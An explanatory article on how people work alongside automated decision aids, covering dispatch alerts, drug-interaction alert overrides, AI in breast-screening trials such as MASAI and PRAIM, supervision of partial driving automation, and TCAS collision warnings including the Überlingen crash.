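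Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses. That is about 28 responses for each extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Many cities would probably accept that increase for a condition in which any delay is dangerous, but not when no ambulances are free.

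### A later trial without alarms

This trial is now old, and surprisingly little has replaced it. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, only two of them randomised trials. They also describe a later analysis of the Copenhagen model's errors, in which 17.1% of its alerts were true. The model tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language, and dispatchers presumably find those calls hard too.

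The other randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place in two Swedish regions. It covered situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance had become free. In half of these situations, a model marked the patient it rated most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange otherwise. The ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, in 68.3% of situations with the model and 62.5% without it.

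The evidence is weak. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias but have only some concerns about the Copenhagen one. The result also concerns patients' vital signs, not their survival.

Still, the Swedish trial's design avoids much of the false alarm problem. The Copenhagen model interrupted dispatchers with alerts that were usually wrong. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who already had to choose between patients pressed a button to get the model's assessment, so a wrong assessment couldn't distract them from something else. But a model used only on request can't help with a hazard that nobody has thought to ask about.

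### Alerts that doctors override

Ignored warnings are a much older problem in hospital prescribing software. The software warns doctors about allergies and potentially dangerous drug combinations, and they can usually dismiss a warning with a click. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), overriding alerts can become a habit that leads doctors to overlook true ones as well.

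A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring alerts that matter. Suppose that 8 out of 100 alerts matter and a doctor overrides 87. If the 13 she accepts include all 8, she misses nothing important. If she accepts 13 at random, she will miss about 7 of the 8. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital also has to find out which alerts its doctors override.

Users are sometimes right to override an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives the example of a reminder to verify a new patient's home medications. The reminder can appear if a doctor opens the form before the hospital's pharmacists have finished their part, when the doctor can do nothing useful about it.

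Better targeting can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* also describes a new system at a large academic hospital that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted more of the rest. This account is second-hand and gives no acceptance figures, so it doesn't show how much behaviour changed.

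*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers, including ibuprofen-type drugs, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), far above the usual rate for drug interaction alerts. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue.

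The overrides also followed a clear pattern. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for patients with a previous prescription for this type of drug, but 96% of the alerts for everyone else. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning could be wrong for some patients, but it would suggest that clinicians read the alerts before overriding them. Because the study had no comparison group, the high acceptance may partly reflect the subject of the alerts as well as their targeting.

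Even an accepted alert doesn't necessarily prevent harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of drug interaction software on patients as unproven.

### What a false alarm costs

Radpour's description of false alarms as "operational friction" fits a suggestion that takes a few seconds to dismiss, but the time adds up over many alarms. In the threshold table, lowering the threshold raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% and adds 1,485 false alarms. If each takes two minutes to check, staff spend about 50 hours to find 8 more hazards, or roughly six hours per hazard. They would otherwise have spent those hours on other patients or other checks, some of which might also have prevented harm.

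People also act on some false alarms. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment agreed with 35% of them, even though they knew the alarm was prone to this error. In a hospital, acting on a false alarm could mean withholding a useful drug from a patient who isn't allergic to it. In the Copenhagen calculation, it means sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one.

The loss of compliance is easy to overlook because it shows up later as missed hazards, which may not be traced back to the false alarms. Suppose that people miss 40% of the hazards that the assistant in the table doesn't flag and 5% of those it does. At the 5% setting, the system then misses 8.5% of all hazards. The 20% setting would reduce this to 5.6% if people kept responding in the same way. But they would get more than three times as many warnings, and only one in twenty would be true. If that made them miss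 8% of the flagged hazards instead of 5%, the benefit of the lower threshold would disappear.

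## Dividing the reading between people and AI in breast screening

Breast screening has most of the problems described so far, but it has trials large enough to count the cancers that screening misses.

Double reading, the standard in European programmes, already combines two imperfect human readers. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides. In Germany the two readers work independently, and a scan goes to a meeting if either finds it suspicious. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict.

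*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in one Danish region, first readers alone found 63.7% of cancers, while double reading with arbitration found 73.9% with almost the same specificity. Double reading requires a second reading of every scan, even though about 99% show no cancer. Many countries are short of radiologists, so they have good reason to want AI to do some of this work.

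### Where the AI comes in

There are four main ways to use AI in double reading. They differ in which human checks they keep and in whether the reader can form an opinion before seeing the AI's assessment.

| Use of the AI | Human check that remains | Does the person judge first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces one reader | One person reads every scan, and others settle disagreements with the AI | Yes, if the AI's result stays hidden |
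| Sorts scans by risk | Two people read high-risk scans, and one person (or nobody) reads the rest | Not if the reader sees the risk score |
| Marks suspicious areas | The same readers as before | Only if the marks stay hidden at first |
| Checks after the decision | Both readers, plus another look at scans the AI flags | Yes |

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, so it couldn't influence their first opinion.

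When AI replaces one of the two human readers, the arbitrators who settle disagreements decide more cases. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women in London and 22 readers working in pairs as arbitrators. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Final sensitivity and specificity were about the same as with two human readers.

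Before arbitration, the reader and the AI had together flagged 32% of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6%. The AI had caught cancers that people missed, but the arbitrators dismissed most of those warnings. They often had a reason to, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 correctly flagged cancers that they overruled and whose location was known.

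### The MASAI trial

Researchers at Lund University combined two of these uses in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design and first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

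Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan without them. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

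*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
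| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% less reading. False alarms hardly changed. Readers recalled only 38.9% of the women the software placed in the top 1%, so they weren't simply obeying it.

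Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the score early. They hoped that a low score would make readers less likely to recall healthy women and that a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. This is sensible, because a faint shadow is more likely to be cancer on a high-risk scan. But a low score could also make a reader go too quickly and miss the rare cancer that scores low.

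They took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI hadn't caused harmful automation bias. But that rate doesn't measure missed cancers, which automation bias can also cause when a reader trusts a low score too much. Radiologists missed cancers this way in the earlier experiments with wrong AI ratings and missing marks.

### What the interval cancers prove

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, provide a better test. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some grow quickly or don't show on a mammogram, but Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous scan.

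MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the AI could save.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial established non-inferiority. But the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, including no difference. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

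The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* gives the same result in absolute terms. There were 21 fewer interval cancers with AI for every 100,000 women screened, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 70 fewer to 28 more.

Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the findings suggest a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the same percentage, from 82 cases compared with 93. The figure correctly describes what happened to these women, but it isn't a proven effect of the AI. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each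 group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of proving it.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging but small enough to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

Sensitivity did rise significantly with AI (p = 0.031), mostly because screening found 76 more cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

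Non-inferiority is still a valuable result when the new method needs 44% less reading. A programme without enough radiologists mainly needs evidence that it can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers, and MASAI gives good reason to think it can. The trial didn't measure deaths, but Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science for *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute for measuring them.

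### Triage, scores and marks

Hernström and colleagues can't say which part of the arrangement accounts for the extra cancers found. In the AI group, unlike the control group, most scans had one reader instead of two, readers knew the risk score, the software marked suspicious areas, and readers had a special instruction for the 1% of scans with the highest scores. Separating the effect of triage from that of the marks would take at least four groups, with triage only, marks only, both and neither.

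Dropping second readings seems unlikely to have found more cancers by itself. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 92% of the AI group's scans had a single reader, and radiologists found only 36 of the group's 244 cancers on those scans. If a second reader would have found about a sixth more, as in the Danish region, dropping the second reading missed about six cancers. The scores, the marks and the instruction would have had to make up for that. But triage could also have helped indirectly, if radiologists who had fewer scans to read looked at each one more carefully.

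Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the control group's scans. This should help, because scans with a score of 10 had two readers in both groups. If readers in the AI group found more of the cancers on those scans, having fewer readers couldn't be the direct cause. The comparison still won't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of its scores, since readers of high-risk scans saw both.

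Comparing MASAI with other trials doesn't settle the question either. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an average increase of 13%, but advises against using that figure because the trials asked different questions. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain might come from its software or from letting readers see the AI's information while they read, both of which differed between trials.

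The gain also seemed to grow, from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues think radiologists may have learned to work with the AI or come to trust it more, though the increase could also be due to chance.

### PRAIM and the safety net

The German study PRAIM kept both human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. The AI, made by Vara, tagged more than half of the scans as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists first read these scans without help, and an alert appeared only if they called one normal. The alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

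Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses made up 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. About one in eleven of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, a good rate for a disease this rare. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the other reader could have flagged some of them without the alert.

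The "normal" tag worked in the opposite order, since radiologists could see it before they opened the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Spending less time on tagged scans is reasonable if the tags are right, but it could also reflect complacency. Readers in the AI group still found 20 cancers on scans tagged as normal.

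Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also estimate a slightly lower recall rate with AI. But radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, so the groups were not randomized. Some radiologists used it for the scans tagged as normal, then switched back to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a higher proportion of suspicious scans.

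Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to correct for this. They gave the most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The correction made a large difference:

| AI group compared with control group | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 8% higher | 17.6% higher |
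| Women recalled | 16% higher | 2.5% lower |

The correction is reasonable, and the results held up under several other methods. In a further check, on a comparison where AI should have had no effect, the difference was only 0.8%. But the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way, so this check can't rule out a fairly large remaining bias. Radiologists may also have chosen their software partly by how worrying a scan looked, which the AI's tag captures only roughly.

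PRAIM is therefore good evidence that a late alert can find cancers in ordinary practice, with many different readers and machines. It is weaker evidence for an increase of exactly 17.6%, and the study had no results on interval cancers when it appeared. (Vara's own staff were also among its authors.)

### Fewer missed cancers or less work

A programme can use AI to find more cancers, to save reading time or to do some of each. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the 2026 British study GEMINI, which compared 17 ways of using AI for the same 10,889 women. In one of them, the background check described in the first section, the AI flagged 1,345 scans that the human readers had cleared. Senior readers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer. The scans of four of those 11 women had already been through arbitration.

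The researchers ran this extra check for real. They simulated the arrangements in which the AI's opinion replaced a second human reading.

| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra check after double reading | 10.4% more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% less |
| Second reader only when both see nothing suspicious | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% less |
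| Extra check, and second reader when both see nothing suspicious | 10.4% more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% less |

The last arrangement looks clearly best in the simulations, but they assume that the first reader would be just as careful without a human colleague reading the same scan. The saving also falls from 31% to 19% if each extra check involves three people instead of one, and 11 cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

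MASAI's figures show how a programme could use some of the saved time for second readings. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 30 cancers in 6,351 scans with scores of 8 or 9, but only 6 in 30,464 scans with lower scores. If a second reader found a sixth more cancers, rereading the scans scored 8 or 9 would find about five more, at roughly 1,300 readings for each, while rereading the lower-scoring scans would find about one in some 30,000 readings. A programme could thus give every scan with a score of 8 or more two readers and still do about 37% less reading than with standard double reading.

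Some places report gains on both measures. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes Danish results in which detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while reading fell by 33.5% and recalls by about 20%. These results don't come from a randomised trial. Sossavi and colleagues combined studies with more than a million examinations and found that cancer detection was, on average, almost the same as with double reading (a ratio of 1.01). They call MASAI the only clear outlier among the triage studies, so other programmes shouldn't count on matching its 29% increase in cancers found.

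### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to finding more cancers is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She then has treatment she didn't need. MASAI found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and 23 more in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do.

Hernström and colleagues reply that the lowest-grade form of the main in situ cancer didn't increase, and that 12 of the 21 extra cases of that cancer were high-grade. This partly eases the concern about overdiagnosis, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 in the control group to 100 in the AI group, and slow-growing invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. However, the AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16, compared with 6 in the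 control group). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the extra cancers as more likely to be a real benefit than overdiagnosis.

PRAIM gives more reason for concern. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the total increase, while the rise in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say some of the in situ cancers might have become invasive by the next screening, and that only follow-up will show how many. Lång and colleagues similarly say of MASAI that a more sensitive method finds extra cancers the first time a programme uses it. They plan to check whether the same women have fewer cancers at the next round, which would suggest that the AI mostly found cancers early. Little or no drop would suggest that it mostly found harmless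 ones.

Another objection is that MASAI tested a single AI product with one make of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists, and they are keeping the trial's mammograms to test newer software on. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. An upgrade may therefore do little to help find the cancers that people miss most.

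In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 British sites and had to adjust its threshold because the scans differed from those in their earlier tests. A programme that copied MASAI's cut-off could therefore put a very different number of scans in the high-risk group.

The radiologists were also unusually well prepared to read scans alone. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read without a second reader. Lång and colleagues doubt that this rule biased the comparison, since it excluded only one person, but they accept that the results may not apply where readers are less experienced. PRAIM included radiologists regardless of experience, which partly addresses this concern, but every scan in that study still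 had two readers.

Finally, all the women in MASAI lived in one part of Sweden. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, raises this in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), along with the lack of data on race and ethnicity. Hernström and colleagues point out that up to 35% of the population they invited had an immigrant background. They acknowledge that Swedish screening starts at 40 and recalls few women, about 2% in this trial. PRAIM recalled about 4%, and British programmes screen women every three years instead of every two years or less, so a cancer missed there has longer to grow before the next screen.

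Two years of follow-up also can't show how readers will behave after using the same software for a decade. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show that AI is safe, radiologists may start to rely on it too much. MASAI's readers had used the software for at most 20 months, and they knew they were in a trial.

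## When the machine does the task and the person supervises

The radiologists in MASAI judged every scan themselves, with the AI's score as an aid. In other work, the machine does the task and a person watches for its failures. Cars can support either arrangement with similar sensors. A driver can do the driving and have the car brake only in an emergency, or she can let the car steer and brake, and take over only when it goes wrong.

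### Watching for rare failures

People are bad at watching for something that seldom happens. During the Second World War, British radar operators seemed to miss more submarines the longer they had been on watch. Norman Mackworth (1948) tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, for two hours. Every few minutes it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

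Part of the decline occurs because people learn that signals are rare and demand more evidence before reporting one, which is a shift in the response criterion. Watching is also tiring. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reject the older idea that people miss signals because the task is too easy to hold their attention.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers in industry automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. They automate the parts they know how to, which leaves the person with the rest, including emergencies nobody planned for. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

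Taking over is difficult too. People's skills decline when they don't use them, and someone who hasn't been controlling a plant doesn't know how it has been running. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds doesn't get that time.

A driver supervising an automated car may have only seconds to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway and sometimes asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. The drivers would probably have been quicker in a real emergency, but the car told them when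 to act, whereas someone supervising a partly automated car often has to notice the failure herself.

Supervising a machine gets harder as the machine improves, because its failures become rarer. Suppose a driver has to intervene once every 1,000 miles, or about every 15 hours at motorway speed, and she catches 90% of the car's failures. One failure then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, but the driver's attention drifts until she catches only half of them, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. Making the car ten times more reliable has then made the car and driver together only twice as safe.

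### Cars that brake in an emergency

Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the person. It monitors the road ahead and brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted enough.

The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for serious or fatal ones. NHTSA's claim that emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes in half is based on the same partnership's data.

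PARTS didn't know how far each car had travelled, so it used the number of times cars were hit from behind as a substitute:

reduction = 1 − (S₁ ÷ C₁) ÷ (S₀ ÷ C₀)

S is the number of times cars hit the vehicle in front, and C is the number of times another vehicle hit them from behind. The 1 stands for cars with emergency braking and the 0 for cars without it. If cars with the feature hit the vehicle in front 500 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars without it had 1,000 of each kind of crash, the estimated reduction would be 50%.

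This assumes that emergency braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. If sudden braking made those crashes 10% more common, the true reduction would be about 44% instead of 49%. Careful drivers may also be more likely to buy well-equipped cars. PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the model year, the weather and many other factors, but it couldn't measure driving style. It also had no data on whether drivers had switched the feature off. If some had, the feature would look less effective than it is.

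These problems seem unlikely to explain a reduction of half, and other data show a similar reduction. UMTRI (2026), a transport research institute at the University of Michigan, used the same basic method on about 12 million newer General Motors vehicles and found 57% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. The two sources agree much less about braking for pedestrians. UMTRI found 35% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, while PARTS found only 8.5% fewer with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users.

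The benefit probably also varies with conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with emergency braking made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes involving older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces. This suggests the feature could improve in those situations, though the study didn't measure its effectiveness directly.

### Cars that drive under supervision

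Partial driving automation keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and General Motors' Super Cruise are examples.

Evidence of a safety benefit is much weaker when the machine does the task and the person supervises. PARTS found that cars with lane-keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back, ran off the road 5.3% less often than cars with no lane features. For cars that could also steer continuously to stay in the centre of the lane, the reduction was 4.4%. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that continuous steering helped. But PARTS couldn't tell when drivers were using continuous steering, or whether every car with the feature had a complete system for partial automation.

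Insurance claims show a similar pattern. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and forward collision warning, and 13% lower for BMWs and Minis with those features. These reductions are far below 49% because the claims also cover accidents that emergency braking can't prevent. Adding partial automation to the Nissans brought no further reduction.

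Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked more closely at the crashes that partial automation might prevent. She compared cars with the system to cars with only emergency braking or lane-keeping assistance, using police reports from 17 states and estimates of miles driven. On motorways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had lower crash rates. She then made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system.

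| Nissan Rogues with partial automation, compared with simpler safety features | Motorways and similar roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end crash rate | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure crash rate | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The advantage was at least as large on the slow roads, so the system probably wasn't the main cause. Buyers who paid for the option may have been safer drivers. Their cars may also have had better headlights, since the advantage in lane departures was larger in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found 11% fewer lane departure crashes on fast roads, but the difference was not statistically significant.

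The check on slow roads isn't perfect either, because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not which roads they drove on. If owners of the better-equipped Nissans did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they used them less. Her figures would then understate the system's benefit on motorways. But this would explain a 43% difference only if they drove 43% fewer miles on slow roads, which seems like a lot.

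The study of Super Cruise had a better comparison group but very few crashes. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had the same crash-avoidance features without it, and found no significant difference. One of its tests included eight relevant crashes of cars with Super Cruise, and the system had been in use around the time of only one. Drivers used Super Cruise for about 18% of their travel on suitable roads, so one or two of the eight crashes would be expected to involve it if it made no difference. Even a result of zero would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

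### What the comparison can prove

The crash figures don't prove that people drive well with a machine as backup but are poor backups themselves. The 49% reduction comes from comparing cars with and without emergency braking, whereas Cicchino and Leslie and colleagues looked for an additional benefit in cars that already had such features.

Partial automation also has fewer crashes to prevent. Cicchino calculates that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. If drivers used the system for half their miles on interstates, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes. Emergency braking would have prevented some of those anyway, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

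The system's benefits and harms could also roughly cancel out. Cicchino cites research in which drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. She also cites studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars don't adequately monitor whether the driver is watching the road or is ready to take control.

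Two senior people at IIHS describe the evidence differently. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, vice president Jessica Jermakian says of lane centring and adaptive cruise control, "We don't see a benefit". In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), president David Harkey says partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", but he gives no figures, and he too worries about distraction. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare crash rates for the same drivers on the same roads with the system on and off.

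Some cars now have no supervising driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, estimate that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They judged from written descriptions which incidents people would have reported to the police, so the exact figure is uncertain. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary cars with partial automation, which are designed to need a driver. But it suggests that the weak results for partial automation aren't simply because machines can't drive safely.

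### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners have a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues emergency instructions that the pilot usually has to carry out. It works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates their distance from the time the replies take, and reads their altitude from the replies. It then estimates how soon each aircraft will be at its closest point. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

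The pilots get a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude. This prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. It orders them to climb, descend or limit their rate of climb or descent, but never to turn. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The system is designed for pilots to start responding within five seconds.

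Safety studies have estimated that TCAS makes a mid-air collision three to five times less likely. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets minimum requirements for the system's calculations in *Annex 10*, assuming that the pilots of the first aircraft respond as instructed:

| The other aircraft | Required reduction in expected collisions |
| --- | --- |
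| Has no TCAS | 82% |
| Has TCAS, and its pilots obey | 96% |
| Has TCAS, but its pilots don't obey | 68% |

An aircraft whose pilots ignore TCAS is more dangerous to others than one that doesn't have it, because the other aircraft gets an order that depends on the first doing the opposite. The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II* also acknowledges that TCAS itself will lead to some near collisions, for instance if the other aircraft reports the wrong altitude or changes course suddenly.

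Many TCAS orders are also unnecessary. TCAS projects an aircraft's path from its current rate of climb or descent, because it has no data on when the pilot intends to level off. Two aircraft about to level off 1,000 feet apart, which is a normal separation, can therefore appear to be on a collision course. Pilots can avoid many of these nuisance alerts by climbing or descending more slowly over the last 1,000 feet.

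*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that when TCAS ordered pilots near Boston to climb, only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as the system assumes, and about a quarter went the wrong way. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and decided there was no danger. They may usually have been right, but a pilot can look at the wrong aircraft, and the other crew may be counting on the pilot to obey.

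### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his screen's usual conflict warning and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him.

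| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster |

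The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, most of them children. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions and thought he had solved the problem.

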